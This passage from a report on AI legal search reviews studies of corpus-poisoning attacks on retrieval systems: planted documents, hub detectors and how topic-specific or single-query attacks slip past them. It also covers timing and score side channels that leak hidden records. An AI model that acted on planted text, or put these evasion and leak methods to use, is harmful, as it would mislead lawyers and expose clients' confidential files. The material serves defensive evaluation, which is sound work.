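One caveat to the highest success rates in these papers is that Geng and colleagues, Qian, and Jung and colleagues mainly targeted Contriever, a 2021 model that was the weakest retriever in the reproduction. Newer models reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Jung and colleagues switched to a more recent model from the Qwen family, their average success rate on HotpotQA fell from 60.8% to 51.2%, and with an OpenAI model it fell to 41.0%.

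The papers also measure success differently. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, was reported to succeed 97% of the time with five planted documents per question, counting any answer that contained the false words. It scored 48.2% in Qian's test, which allowed one planted document and used a language model to judge whether the answer actually endorsed the claim.

### Would the attacks work on legal documents?

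No published study seems to have tested corpus poisoning on a legal collection. Qian names law as a field that still needs testing. Heimann and colleagues tested attacks on contracts in what they believe is the first security evaluation of how contract-analysis systems take in documents, but they measured whether software can spot planted instructions, not whether a search would return them. Any success rate for a law firm is therefore an inference from tests on encyclopedia articles, web pages and financial questions.

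Some features of legal work should help an attacker. The files of one matter form a small collection, so a planted document has fewer others to outrank. Qian's documents reached the top ten results for 86.4% of queries in a collection of 100,000 passages and 74.2% in one of 21 million. Language models also sometimes ignore a planted claim that contradicts what they learned in training, as Qian observed with well-established constants such as the speed of light. They have not learned the cap in a private contract, so they lack that basis for rejecting a false one.

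Other features should make an attack harder. A firm's software cuts each document into chunks at points the attacker may not be able to predict, so a carefully balanced passage might be split in two. If the software also adds a summary to the start of every chunk, the chunk's embedding changes further. Contracts also contain many clauses that closely match a lawyer's question, and the planted clause has to rank above them. But an opponent can make an attack easier by planting far more than the roughly 0.01% of a collection that many of these studies allow.

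### Filters, rerankers and keyword search

Keyword search stops the crudest attacks. None of the passages that Zhong and colleagues made for Contriever reached the first 20 results under BM25, and passages designed to fool BM25 also failed. But fluent text on the right subject contains the right keywords, so adding BM25 to the embedding search reduced Qian's rate only from 84.6% to 79.2%. A reranker alone reduced it to 73.2%, and both together reduced it to 67.3%. When Qian took the reranker into account while writing the planted documents, the rate with the reranker alone rose to 79.4%.

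Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text, so gibberish scores high. The word-substitution passages in the tests by Li, Lupart and colleagues had perplexities from about 6,000 to 59,000, compared with 159 to 522 for their own attack. Qian's documents averaged 32.4, close to the 28.4 of genuine passages, and a filter set at 50 caught 8.7% of them. Ten human reviewers flagged 14.7% of Qian's documents as suspicious and 7.3% of genuine ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They flagged 83.3% of passages made with the 2023 method.

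Rewording the user's question before the search does little to stop attacks that aim at a group of similar questions. Against Geng and colleagues' attack, rewording reduced the share of queries with a planted text in the top five results from 94.2% to 90.0% on one collection and from 84.4% to 68.8% on another. Giving the model more passages generally helped the attack, because it let in more planted texts. Training the retriever to recognise planted text has achieved little so far. A preliminary attempt by Li, Lupart and colleagues lowered the success of their own attack by 7.9% in relative terms.

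A different approach is meant to limit the influence of any planted text that the search returns. The system answers the question once from each retrieved passage and then takes a majority vote. In Qian's tests, this cut the share of endorsed false claims from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Combining it with keyword search and reranking lowered the share to 21.3%, but answers took 11 times as long.

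Voting suits questions that many documents answer, but in a law firm often only a few do. If only the signed contract states the cap, nine of ten passages may not mention it, and two planted passages can outvote the correct one.

Jung and colleagues found a similar drawback in TrustRAG, a defence that removes retrieved documents if they form tight clusters or conflict with what the model learned in training. It was the most effective of the seven defences they tested. But on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events, it removed 91% of the retrieved documents when there was no attack, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. NeoQA is relevant to law firms because their private contracts are not in the model's training data either. Near-identical contracts also form tight clusters without any attack.

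Software that looks for planted instructions can raise many false alarms on contracts. Heimann and colleagues ran eleven such guards on 683 commercial contracts without any planted text. Four guards flagged between 61% and 92% of these contracts, while others flagged almost none but missed most attacks. When the general-purpose language model Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the contracts and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 checked its alarms, the pair caught 90% of the planted instructions with no false alarms.

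Even a perfect guard of this kind would let through the ten bland memos or a fake amendment with a higher cap, because neither contains instructions to a machine. Limiting the search to one matter keeps out text planted in other files, but not text that an opponent has planted in the matter's own file.

### Searching for hubs

Habler and colleagues look for planted text by its effect on search results. Their open-source scanner runs thousands of sample queries through the index and counts how often each item appears in the results, giving more weight to high positions. It then measures how far each count is above the median. The median works better here than the mean because a few enormous hubs would raise the mean and so look less unusual.

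The scanner also sorts the sample queries by topic and calculates how widely an item's appearances are spread:

spread = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log n

Here n is the number of topics and pⱼ is the share of the item's appearances that come from topic j. An item that appears equally often for every topic scores 1, and one that appears for only one topic scores 0. Planted hubs designed to attract all kinds of queries scored 0.92, while those aimed at one topic scored 0.06.

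Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. The ten most suspicious items, an alert budget of 0.2%, included nine of the ten planted hubs. The 20 most suspicious included all ten, so half of those alerts were false. In a collection of 5,005 financial texts with five planted hubs, the five most suspicious items were the planted ones.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the scanner detects planted documents. The 90% figure comes from images. In the financial collection, software optimised the planted hubs directly as vectors, without having to find text that would produce them. A hub made of real text is likely to be less extreme and so harder to find.

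The scanner can also miss a hub aimed at one topic. Habler and colleagues added 15 harmless hubs to a collection that held ten planted, topic-specific hubs. The harmless hubs filled all ten places on the review list, so the scan found none of the planted ones. A second scan, using only queries on the targeted topic, found all ten planted hubs. A law firm would therefore need separate scans for indemnities, termination, limitation periods and any other topic an attacker might target.

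Attacks on single queries are a more serious gap. Qian's documents and those of Jung and colleagues each target one query, so they may never be retrieved often enough to look like hubs. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may escape detection, and they have not yet tested the scanner against attackers who know about it and adapt.

The scanner also becomes less accurate as the share of planted text rises. When up to 2% of the text was planted, it ranked planted items above ordinary ones every time. At 30%, it did so 80% of the time in the financial collection and 69% of the time among medical abstracts, compared with 50% for random guessing. Habler and colleagues consider attacks on that scale unlikely and easy to notice in other ways. This is reasonable for a company's internal library, but in a discovery database the opponent may have supplied nearly every document.

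### Would boilerplate set off the alarm?

Contracts repeat much of their wording, and whether a hub scanner flags it depends on how exact the repetition is. Take the earlier collection of 5,000 chunks, in which 10,000 queries return 20 chunks each and a chunk appears 40 times on average. Suppose 200 of the chunks are versions of the same indemnity clause and 400 of the queries ask about indemnities. Those queries return 8,000 results. If small differences in wording spread the results evenly across the 200 versions, each version appears 40 times, which is the average.

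If the 200 clauses are identical, however, their scores tie, and the software may break the tie in the same order every time. The same 20 copies would then appear 400 times each, ten times the average, and look like hubs. The scanner can lower the scores of large groups of near-duplicates, which should help with this but might also help an attacker who plants dozens of copies of the same text. Habler and colleagues report no test of either effect on contracts.

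Cover pages and lists of definitions are probably a bigger source of false alarms. Retrievers tend to rank short texts that repeat a name higher, so a cover page would probably score high on both frequency and spread. It would be a genuine hub that nobody planted, and like the 15 harmless hubs, it could push a planted document off the review list.

Habler and colleagues measured false alarms on a million ordinary web passages. None scored above 10, whereas the planted hubs in their other tests scored between 13 and 17. They therefore suggest investigating anything above 10. But the planted hubs came from collections of about 5,000 items, and scores from collections of such different sizes may not be comparable. Web passages also contain less repeated wording than a firm's contracts. A firm could get a better baseline by scanning its own closed matters, recording which cover pages and standard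 clauses are flagged, and excluding them from later alerts.

In discovery, parties normally stamp every page with a number that shows who produced it, so a firm can also sort the scanner's alerts by source. A few hubs from each party would be unremarkable. If nearly all the hubs came from one opponent and concerned the disputed defect, someone should read those documents and rerun the search without them.

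## Why does a search miss the authority that controls the case?

A search can also fail by leaving a document out, and in court the most serious omission is a decision that the judge must follow. Rule 3.3(a)(2) of the ABA's Model Rules forbids a lawyer to knowingly withhold controlling authority that the lawyer knows to be directly adverse to the client and that the other side has not cited. Minnesota's version, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes as *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, has the same wording. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* acknowledges that the rule can seem counterintuitive, since lawyers are supposed to win their clients' cases.

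The North Carolina State Bar considered whether the duty to disclose extends to rulings by lower courts and courts of the same rank, and concluded that it covers only authority that controls the particular tribunal. The lawyer has to work out which authority that is. But the lawyer can't withhold a controlling case just because there is an argument against applying it. The Federal Bar Association's *The FBA Ethics Minute* gives the example of lawyers who withheld an appellate decision because they thought they could distinguish it (show that it did not apply). The judge disagreed with that approach, and their firm paid part of the settlement.

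A lawyer whose search misses a case does not know about it, so failing to disclose it does not break this rule. Missing the case may still breach the separate duty of competence, and the client may lose a lawsuit they would have settled with better advice.

### An error that leaves no trace

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, divides the errors in AI-assisted legal drafting into errors of commission, such as an invented citation, and errors of omission, such as a missed controlling decision. A lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking the case up, but can find a missed decision only by doing the research again because, Williams writes, "nothing in the output points to what is absent". As an example, he cites a New York judge's complaint about "jurisdictional slippage", such as AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's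 intermediate appeals court.

Reviewing the output can reveal some omissions, so Williams goes a little too far in concluding that it cannot do so even in principle. If an answer relies on an overruled case, looking up that case will normally reveal the decision that overruled it. A competent reader will also ask why an answer for a California court cites only New York decisions. The hardest omission to notice is probably a second controlling case when the answer already cites one.

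Checking can also take longer than the original research. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) had law students and a paralegal answer questions on Canadian law, which took two to three hours for every eight questions. Judging the cases retrieved by several search systems took more than an hour per question. This was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a lawyer who has to redo a search to check it may save no time.

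Most research on errors in legal AI has studied what tools get wrong in their answers rather than what they leave out. A Stanford team led by Varun Magesh tested commercial research tools, including some that vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those figures are out of date because the products have since changed. They also count incorrect or unsupported answers, so they don't measure how often a tool missed a controlling case.

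### Similar facts and different words

Suppose a software supplier deliberately copied a customer's product, and their contract caps the supplier's liability at $1 million. The customer sues in a California court, and the supplier's lawyer asks a search tool whether the cap is enforceable. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. That decision may well control the case, but it arose from a dispute about barbecue sauce. A New York decision about a software licence resembles the question more closely and would probably rank higher.

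The facts of a case are often a poor guide to what lawyers use it for. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) mentions *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a British case that courts around the world cite on points of law unrelated to snails, although its facts concern a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it.

Searches can also match the subject and miss the legal issue. When Zhao and colleagues asked what happens to an ex-partner who keeps entering a home without permission, two systems returned a passage about police entering a murder suspect's trailer. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* describes a search for "reverse 404b", the use of another person's past acts to clear a defendant. The embedding models returned only results about the ordinary rule, which prosecutors typically use to bring up the defendant's own past acts.

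A search that misses the right case can look successful because it returns cases on the right topic. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for help with writing legal briefs, reports a review of 40 searches in which no model found the cited case among its first five results. In the vast majority, the models found at least one case on the right topic. Both reviewed models found cases that a lawyer could plausibly have cited instead in only two of the 40 searches.

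A search is more likely to miss the controlling authority when the question and the authority use different words, though better embedding models can reduce this problem. Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions that shared as few words as possible with the passages that answered them. Two general-purpose models, from OpenAI and Google, retrieved the right passage for 52% and 53% of the questions. A model trained on legal text retrieved it for 86%. Their company, Isaacus, sells that model.

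### Court, date and later treatment

Whether a decision binds a court depends on how that court is related to the one that made the decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives the example of the UK Supreme Court, which can bind the High Court but can't be bound by it. A decision can also lose its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the judges who made it disregarded a precedent that bound them.

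A search system computes a chunk's vector once, from its text, and uses that vector for every user on every date. A New York decision can bind a trial court in New York but not one in California, yet its vector is the same in both searches. The vector also stays the same after another court overrules the decision, because the text of the opinion doesn't change. An embedding of the text alone therefore can't show whether the decision binds a particular court today. The court's name and the date may affect the vector of the first page, but a chunk from page 20 often contains neither.

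*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* similarly argues that a system can't infer a statute's repeal or invalidation from how often other texts mention it. An amending act usually states only the new wording, so to find out what the law said on a past date, software has to apply all the earlier amendments in sequence. Courts can also change the accepted meaning of a provision while its text stays the same. The paper is theoretical, with no experiment, and deals mainly with legislation, but the basic point also applies to case law.

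One of the New Jersey defenders' real queries asked whether *State v. Pena-Flores*, a 2009 decision on searching cars without a warrant, was still good law. In *State v. Witt* (2015), the state's Supreme Court abandoned the *Pena-Flores* test and returned to an older one from 1981, but only for later searches. A lawyer therefore needs to know when the police searched the car as well as which decision is newer.

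### When the source outweighs the subject

Embeddings also pick up features that have no bearing on the legal question, such as a text's language or publisher. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, measured this with pairs of summaries of the same court case. In simplified form, each embedding x is the sum of a part z for the subject and a part c for the source. If the two parts are at right angles, the similarity of two texts is:

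x₀ · x₁ = z₀ · z₁ + c₀ · c₁

Suppose someone uses a LexisNexis summary to search for Wikipedia's summary of the same case. The Wikipedia summary might score 0.60 for matching subject and 0 for matching source, while a LexisNexis summary of a different case might score 0.45 and 0.30. The search would then rank the wrong case first, with a total of 0.75 against 0.60.

Fan and colleagues used LEACE, an existing method that finds the directions in which the sources differ and removes them while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table shows how often the first result was the matching summary before and after this correction, using the multilingual model E5-base. The first two rows cover US Supreme Court cases and the others cover Swiss federal cases.

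| Summaries matched | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 18.8 | 34.1 |
| LexisNexis and Oyez | 57.5 | 75.8 |
| German and French | 17.8 | 74.8 |
| French and Italian | 82.1 | 97.9 |

The Swiss results suggest that a lawyer who searches in French could miss a leading decision available only in German. A firm that keeps memos, briefs and court opinions in one index might have a similar problem, because a question phrased like a memo may be embedded closer to memos than to the controlling opinion.

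The correction has not yet proved useful for ordinary questions. Fan and colleagues compared documents with other documents, and a correction trained on Supreme Court summaries barely changed average scores on five other legal search tasks. The method also requires labels for the feature to be removed. Using it to remove differences between courts would be a mistake here, because it would erase what little information the vectors contain about jurisdiction.

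### Too many documents in front

A search can miss a controlling case even when the case is fairly similar to the question. As Bacellar (2026) states in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, a top-k search misses the controlling document whenever at least k other documents score higher.

If a fraction p of a collection of N documents scores higher than the controlling case, N⁺ is about p × N. Even if only one document in 10,000 does, that is 500 documents in a collection of five million, and raising k from 10 to 20 will not help. Planted text can push the case further down the ranking. In Bacellar's example from software security, someone asks whether a flaw still has no fix. The notice announcing the fix ranks 420th of 2,300 documents because it describes a release and shares little wording with the question.

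An overruled case can rank near the top of the search results because a lawyer's question may use the vocabulary of the old rule, which the old opinion explains at length. Bacellar tested this with 122 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions, where one decision in each pair overruled the other. All 244 opinions were in the collection. A search passed if its first five results included the decision now in force and did not include an overruled decision without its successor.

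Embedding search passed on 17.2% of the queries and BM25 keyword search on 89.3%. A two-stage method, which first finds the document that the question resembles and then looks for later documents that supersede it, passed on 92.6%. That is only about four more queries than BM25, so ordinary keyword search provided most of the benefit. BM25 probably did well because an opinion that overrules a case has to discuss it, usually by name. The collection also had only 244 opinions, while a real one contains thousands of later decisions that mention the old case without overruling it.

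Bacellar defines the correct results with two operations. The closure cl(A) adds to a set of documents A everything that supersedes any of them. The front of a set keeps only the documents that nothing else in the set supersedes. The search should therefore return:

front(cl(A))

If A contains an opinion from 1950 that a 1980 opinion overruled, the closure contains both and the front contains only the later one.

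This works well for software fixes but less well for law. Under Bacellar's definition, if a second decision supersedes a first and a third supersedes the second, the third also supersedes the first. But *Witt* restored the 1981 test that *Pena-Flores* had changed, so the oldest decision in that chain stated the current law again. Courts also often overrule an opinion on one point and leave the rest in force. A legal version would have to record which point each later decision affected.

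### What the benchmarks measure

Few benchmarks measure whether a system misses binding authority. The embedding comparison by Butler and colleagues tests only relevance. One of its tasks is to match legal keywords to Singaporean judgments, and the researchers removed each judgment's cover sheet so that models would have to rely on the substance. That makes sense for a test of meaning, but a cover sheet normally shows the court and the date.

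*Legal RAG Bench* draws its 4,876 passages from one book, a guide to criminal law and procedure for judges in the Australian state of Victoria. It therefore tests whether a search finds the right passage in a guide, without requiring a choice between binding and non-binding decisions. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search found the labelled passage for only 52% of questions, but 76.5% of answers were correct. The language models must have answered some questions correctly using other passages or what they had learned in training.

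Zhao and colleagues' test is closer to real legal research. They used a language model to write questions based on actual Canadian cases, and their legal annotators supplied the answers. The test has 532 questions and 588 documents to search. They tried 46 combinations of model, method and chunk size. The best overall retrieved 45.6% of the labelled cases in its first ten results and 63.1% in its first 25, while BM25 retrieved 19.3% and 30.9%. Isaacus's legal model, which came first in both of the company's own studies, did slightly worse here than its general-purpose rivals.

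These figures understate how useful the results were, because experts who reviewed 30 of the questions found that many results outside the labelled set were relevant. A lawyer rarely needs every relevant case, so missing half of them may do no harm unless the binding case is among them. The benchmark can't show how often searches missed the binding case. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they largely ignored how much weight each court's decisions carry and whether a case was still current.

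The public-defender study has the most realistic queries, 170 of them from practising lawyers. In its public collection of 96,032 paragraphs, the best model returned 37.1% of the relevant paragraphs in its first five results. Most of the collection comes from briefs, which cite authority but are not authority themselves.

Even when a search retrieves the right opinion, a language model can miss that the opinion overruled an earlier case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of 236 Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier cases each had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all the overruled cases for 73.3% of the opinions and GPT-5 for 71.2%. GPT-5's rate was 82.5% for opinions since 1954 but 35.3% for those before 1882, although only 17 opinions were that old. Some models named one overruled case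 and left out a second. Newer models probably do better.

A test that scores only the final answer can hide a missing authority. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) examined a Qwen-family model's correct answers to civil-law questions. When the model had failed a separate test of finding the right statute, 64.1% of its correct answers lacked the right authority, compared with 23.3% when it had passed.

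For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys wrote 413 questions on US law, each with a list of points and authorities that a correct answer must include. An answer fails if it lacks any of them or if any link it cites is invalid. The overall score therefore counts missed authority, but mixes it with other errors.

| Study | What counts as success | Best result | Measures missed binding authority? |
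|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | Relevant texts near the top of the first ten | 83.0 out of 100 on judicial texts | No |
| Butler and Butler | Labelled passage among the results | 86% | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Labelled cases in the first ten | 45.6% | No |
| *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* | Relevant paragraphs in the first five | 37.1% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Naming every overruled case after reading the opinion | 73.3% | No, it tests recognition |
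| Bacellar | Decision now in force among the first five | 92.6% | Yes, for overruled cases |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Every required point and authority in the answer | 42.9% | Partly |

None of these figures estimates how often a lawyer's search tool misses a controlling case in practice. Bacellar measures one cause of omission in a small collection, and no study in the table isolates cases that a search missed because it ranked decisions from the wrong court above them.

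### Filters by court and date

The most direct remedy is to search the binding courts separately. If B(c) is the set of courts whose decisions bind court c, and t is today's date, the search covers only:

{d ∈ D : court(d) ∈ B(c) and date(d) ≤ t}

In the software example, this filter removes the New York decision and leaves the barbecue-sauce case with far fewer competitors. Public decisions normally come with the court and date attached, so the filter doesn't depend on the wording of each chunk.

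Choosing B(c) takes legal judgment because it depends on the legal question as well as the court. Even a federal trial court in California must follow the California Supreme Court on California contract law, and one lawsuit may raise both federal and state questions. The date condition also needs care because a decision from 1963 can still bind, and a filter that keeps only recent cases may remove the controlling one.

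A strict filter also removes persuasive authority, which a lawyer needs when no binding court has decided the point. A safer design would run one search limited to the binding courts and another without that limit, then show the results in separate lists. If the first list contains nothing useful, the binding courts may not have decided the point.

Some systems give higher courts extra weight instead. *Legal-R1* (2026), which searches Chinese cases, reranks results using an authority score of 1.1, 1.05 or 1.0, depending on the court's level. If the system multiplies similarity by this score, a top-court case with a similarity of 0.72 scores 0.79 and still ranks below a lower-court case at 0.80. A court's level is also a poor guide to whether its decisions are binding in the United States, where appeals courts at the same level in different states don't bind each other.

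### Citation graphs and citators

A citation graph links each decision to the decisions it cites. From the New York case, software could follow the links back to older decisions and forward to newer ones. These links can lead to a controlling case that looks nothing like the question, as with the many decisions that cite *Donoghue*. They are less useful for a new decision that few courts have cited. A famous case may have thousands of links, so the software still has to rank what it finds.

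In commercial citators such as Shepard's and KeyCite, legal editors label each citation to show whether the later court followed, criticised or overruled the earlier case. Checking search results against a citator should catch most overruled cases and identify the decisions that replaced them. It helps little when the search has returned only valid decisions from the wrong state.

The New Jersey defenders' office considered searching all state and federal case law but judged this too unreliable without information on which decisions were still good law. The study cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The office instead searches its own briefs and guidance, which include alerts about overturned cases.

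Citators make mistakes too. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, cite two earlier studies that found commercial services missing or mislabelling a substantial share of negative treatment. They then tested whether language models could label 239 citations from the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable label from five broad groups 79.1% of the time. It recognised 21 of the 30 cases that a later court had invalidated, too few for a lawyer to rely on it alone. Stronger models have appeared since, but before replacing editors they would still need testing on cases that nobody has already flagged as negative.

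### A second search for adverse authority

Lawyers tend to ask questions that favour their client, and running a second search for the opposite answer may do little to correct this. In Baral's tests on Quebec statutes, adding or removing a negation was among the changes that barely affected the output of embedding models. Searches for "cases enforcing a liability cap" and "cases refusing to enforce a liability cap" could therefore return nearly the same cases.

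The second search should instead use the legal grounds on which a court might reject the cap, such as wilful injury, gross negligence or unconscionability. A language model can suggest such grounds, and a lawyer in the field would know most of them. None of the studies described here measures how many adverse controlling cases this method finds, but it takes only a few extra searches and would probably have found the barbecue-sauce decision.

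### Agents that search repeatedly

An AI agent can combine these remedies and adjust its searches based on what it finds. It might read the New York decision, notice that the court applied New York law, and search again for California cases. That search might return a case that mentions section 1668 of the state's Civil Code, which restricts contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own wrongdoing. Searching for that section number would then lead to the barbecue-sauce decision, which interprets it. A single top-k search can't use terms that appear only in its results.

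Zhao and colleagues tested a simple version of this, which drafts an answer, adds it to the next search query and repeats the process for three rounds. The draft often contains legal terms missing from the question. Their best overall configuration used this method, although plain embedding search was only slightly behind on average.

Drozdov and colleagues provide the best current evidence on full agents. They tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The agents could search the web and a public case-law database called CourtListener, read whole documents and save what they found for later use. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 8.7% without tools. Tools added an average of 22.5 percentage points, and the weakest model with tools scored higher than the strongest without them.

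Questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law were no harder for the agents than the rest, with an average success rate of 28.7%. This suggests that agents can often deal with outdated authority. But they succeeded on only 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of other questions. Success rates also varied by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law.

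The study compared repeated searching with no search at all, so it doesn't show that searching many times is better than searching once. Models that searched more did not tend to do better. Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 11.7 turns per question, the fewest of any model, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 and got 15.5% fully right. Stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and checking what they had found. Models released since June may well score higher, but even the best agent in this study gave incomplete or wrong answers to more than half of the questions.

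An agent also cannot find a decision that is missing from every collection it can search. When Demir and Canbaz looked for the full text of 329 later decisions on CourtListener in August 2025, they could retrieve only 239, partly because some citations used a commercial format that the site could not resolve. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) reports that existing legal search agents are not trained to keep to the law in force on the relevant date. It proposes training them on dated questions and giving them a structured search of statutes.

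An agent may also stop searching too soon because it has found a plausible set of cases. *MAP-Law* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a list of the legal elements that a claim requires and lets it continue until it has support for each one. In 50 invented Chinese labour disputes, this method covered every listed element in an average of 3.4 rounds, while a version following fixed rules covered 78%. The researchers supplied the lists and measured coverage within their own system, so the result is little evidence of whether the final advice would be correct.

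The same method could work for finding controlling authority if the list included items such as "searched the state's highest court" and "checked later treatment of every cited case". The agent could then give the lawyer the completed list along with its answer. The lawyer would see whether the agent had skipped a search, but still could not tell whether a search had missed a decision.

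## How is retrieval limited to one matter, and what does the limit cost?

Matter-level scoping limits each search to the matter a lawyer is working on. *Security for Legal SaaS*, an online course for software developers, gives three conditions for access: the lawyer's role allows reading documents, the firm has assigned the lawyer to the matter, and no ethical wall keeps the lawyer out. For user u working on matter m, the search should then cover only:

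{d ∈ D : matter(d) = m and cleared(u, m)}

Here cleared(u, m) is true only if all three conditions hold.

Software can apply this rule after the search, during it, or beforehand by dividing the index. The effect on search performance depends largely on selectivity, the share of the collection that passes the filter. A matter with 200 of a firm's 50,000 chunks has a selectivity of 0.4%.

| Design | What keeps other matters out | Extra storage | Speed and recall | When a wall goes up |
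|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | A check on each result | None | Fast, but can miss nearly everything in a small matter | The next check refuses the lawyer |
| Filter during the search | A condition inside the database | Very little | Varies with the search method; exact search of a small matter is fast and complete | The next search excludes the matter |
| Separate index for each matter | The search never opens other indexes | Little, unless matters share documents | Fast, with no loss from filtering | The lawyer loses access to one index |
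| Partitions shared by groups | The division, plus a filter where a partition is mixed | From about 10% to several times the original | Fast, with high recall in tests | The lawyer's searches go to different partitions, and some chunks may have to move |

### Filtering after the search

The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source permissions system, describes filtering after the search. The application retrieves candidates from the vector database, checks whether the user may read each one, discards the forbidden ones and passes the rest to the language model. To make up for the discarded candidates, the documentation recommends requesting two to three times as many as needed.

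A developer can add this check to an existing system without changing the index, and it keeps forbidden text from the model as long as it works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as insufficient on its own. The database has already returned the forbidden chunk to the application, so a single faulty check lets that chunk reach the model.

The cost in recall can be enormous. Suppose a lawyer on the 200-chunk matter wants five results, and the software fetches 25 candidates, more than OpenFGA recommends. If a chunk's rank has nothing to do with its matter, the candidates contain this many permitted chunks on average:

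25 × 200 / 50,000 = 0.1

About nine searches in ten would return nothing. On average, the best permitted chunk would rank about 249th and the fifth best about 1,244th. The software would therefore need well over a thousand candidates to return five permitted chunks reliably. OpenFGA recommends a different method for users who can read relatively few documents.

In practice, rank depends on the matter. If a question is about a product that appears in only one file, that file's chunks will rank higher. A question about a standard clause gives the right file little advantage, because other files contain nearly the same wording. If the 200 near-identical indemnity caps described earlier were ranked in random order, the right one would be among the 25 candidates only one time in eight.

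Arceo and Narsing measured the loss with sqlite-vec, a small database that could not apply their tenant filter during the search. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed and filtered them afterwards. Recall@5 is the share of the right chunks that appear in the first five results. It fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks in the collection to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. With databases that filter during the search, it stayed at 1.000 at every size.

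The figures fall in exact inverse proportion to the size of the collection, which suggests that regularities in the test data shaped the result. A firm's own figures would follow this pattern less closely. The filter added less than 3 milliseconds even at 50,000 chunks, so a firm that monitored only speed would see nothing wrong.

The filter correctly removes other clients' clauses to protect confidentiality, but only after they have pushed the relevant clause from the lawyer's own matter out of the search results. The language model then receives an empty list and may report that the contract has no indemnity cap.

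Telling a lawyer that the filter removed some results would breach confidentiality. The course *Security for Legal SaaS* gives the example of a lawyer who searches for a company's acquisition and sees the message "2 results hidden due to an ethical wall". The lawyer now knows that the firm has an adverse matter involving that company. The course therefore recommends removing results without notifying the user.

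When the filter runs after the search, however, even an empty list reveals that other files contained better matches, because a 200-chunk matter always has five chunks to return. Software can avoid this by fetching more candidates until it has five permitted ones, but this slows the search, and the extra time may give a similar hint.

Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that such hints can add up to a serious leak. They studied widely used databases that run a query over everyone's data and then remove the results the user isn't allowed to see. An ordinary user could recover entire hidden records from PostgreSQL by sending many carefully chosen queries and measuring the response times. In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, the relevance scores of permitted documents revealed words, and sometimes approximate passages, from hidden ones.

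Those scores come from BM25, which calculates word weights from all the indexed documents, including ones the user can't read. Hybrid search often uses the same formula, so a law firm's system could have the same flaw if it shows scores to users. Espiritu and Cash did not test vector search, and their attacks need more control over queries than a simple search box allows. In one PostgreSQL set-up, they stopped the timing leak by reorganising the index so that each search touched only the user's own records.

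### Filtering during the search

A database that filters during the search stores a matter identifier with each vector and excludes chunks from other matters before it chooses the nearest ones, so all five results are permitted chunks. This adds little time. In Arceo and Narsing's system, the whole access check took about 19 milliseconds, most of it spent confirming the user's identity, while the language model took several seconds to answer.

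The simplest method selects the matter's chunks and compares the question with each one. For 200 chunks with vectors of a thousand numbers, that takes 200,000 multiplications, a trivial amount of work. Because the comparison is exhaustive, the filter does not reduce recall.

Large collections usually rely on approximate search, which follows links between neighbouring vectors and works poorly with a narrow filter. The most common design, HNSW, builds its links across the whole firm's collection, so most of a chunk's neighbours may belong to other matters. A search that avoids those forbidden chunks may find no path to the permitted ones. It can still reach them if it is allowed to pass through forbidden chunks without returning them, but then most of its steps go to chunks it can't use.

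*RACORN* (2026) measured recall and search time when the filter admitted from 3% down to 0.1% of the collection. Two methods designed for filtered search, ACORN-1 and NaviX, lost recall as the filter narrowed. Plain HNSW kept its recall, but its search time grew in inverse proportion to the share admitted, so searching a matter a tenth the size took roughly ten times as long. The paper's own method kept recall above 0.95 throughout and reached 0.9 recall 1.2 to 10 times as fast as plain HNSW.

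A small matter doesn't need such a method, because the system can compare the query with every chunk in the matter instead. *FAVOR* (2026) switches to this exhaustive comparison when less than 1% of the collection passes the filter, a threshold its developers chose from measurements. The 200-chunk matter is well below that threshold.

Some databases don't switch to exhaustive search when they should. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, tested three common systems on a collection of films and reviews. Milvus switched to exhaustive search for narrow filters, which kept its recall stable. The PostgreSQL extension pgvector often chose an approximate search even when an exhaustive one would have found everything in about the same time. A law firm should therefore ask a vendor whether the database filters during the search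 and how it searches the firm's smallest matters.

### A separate index for each matter

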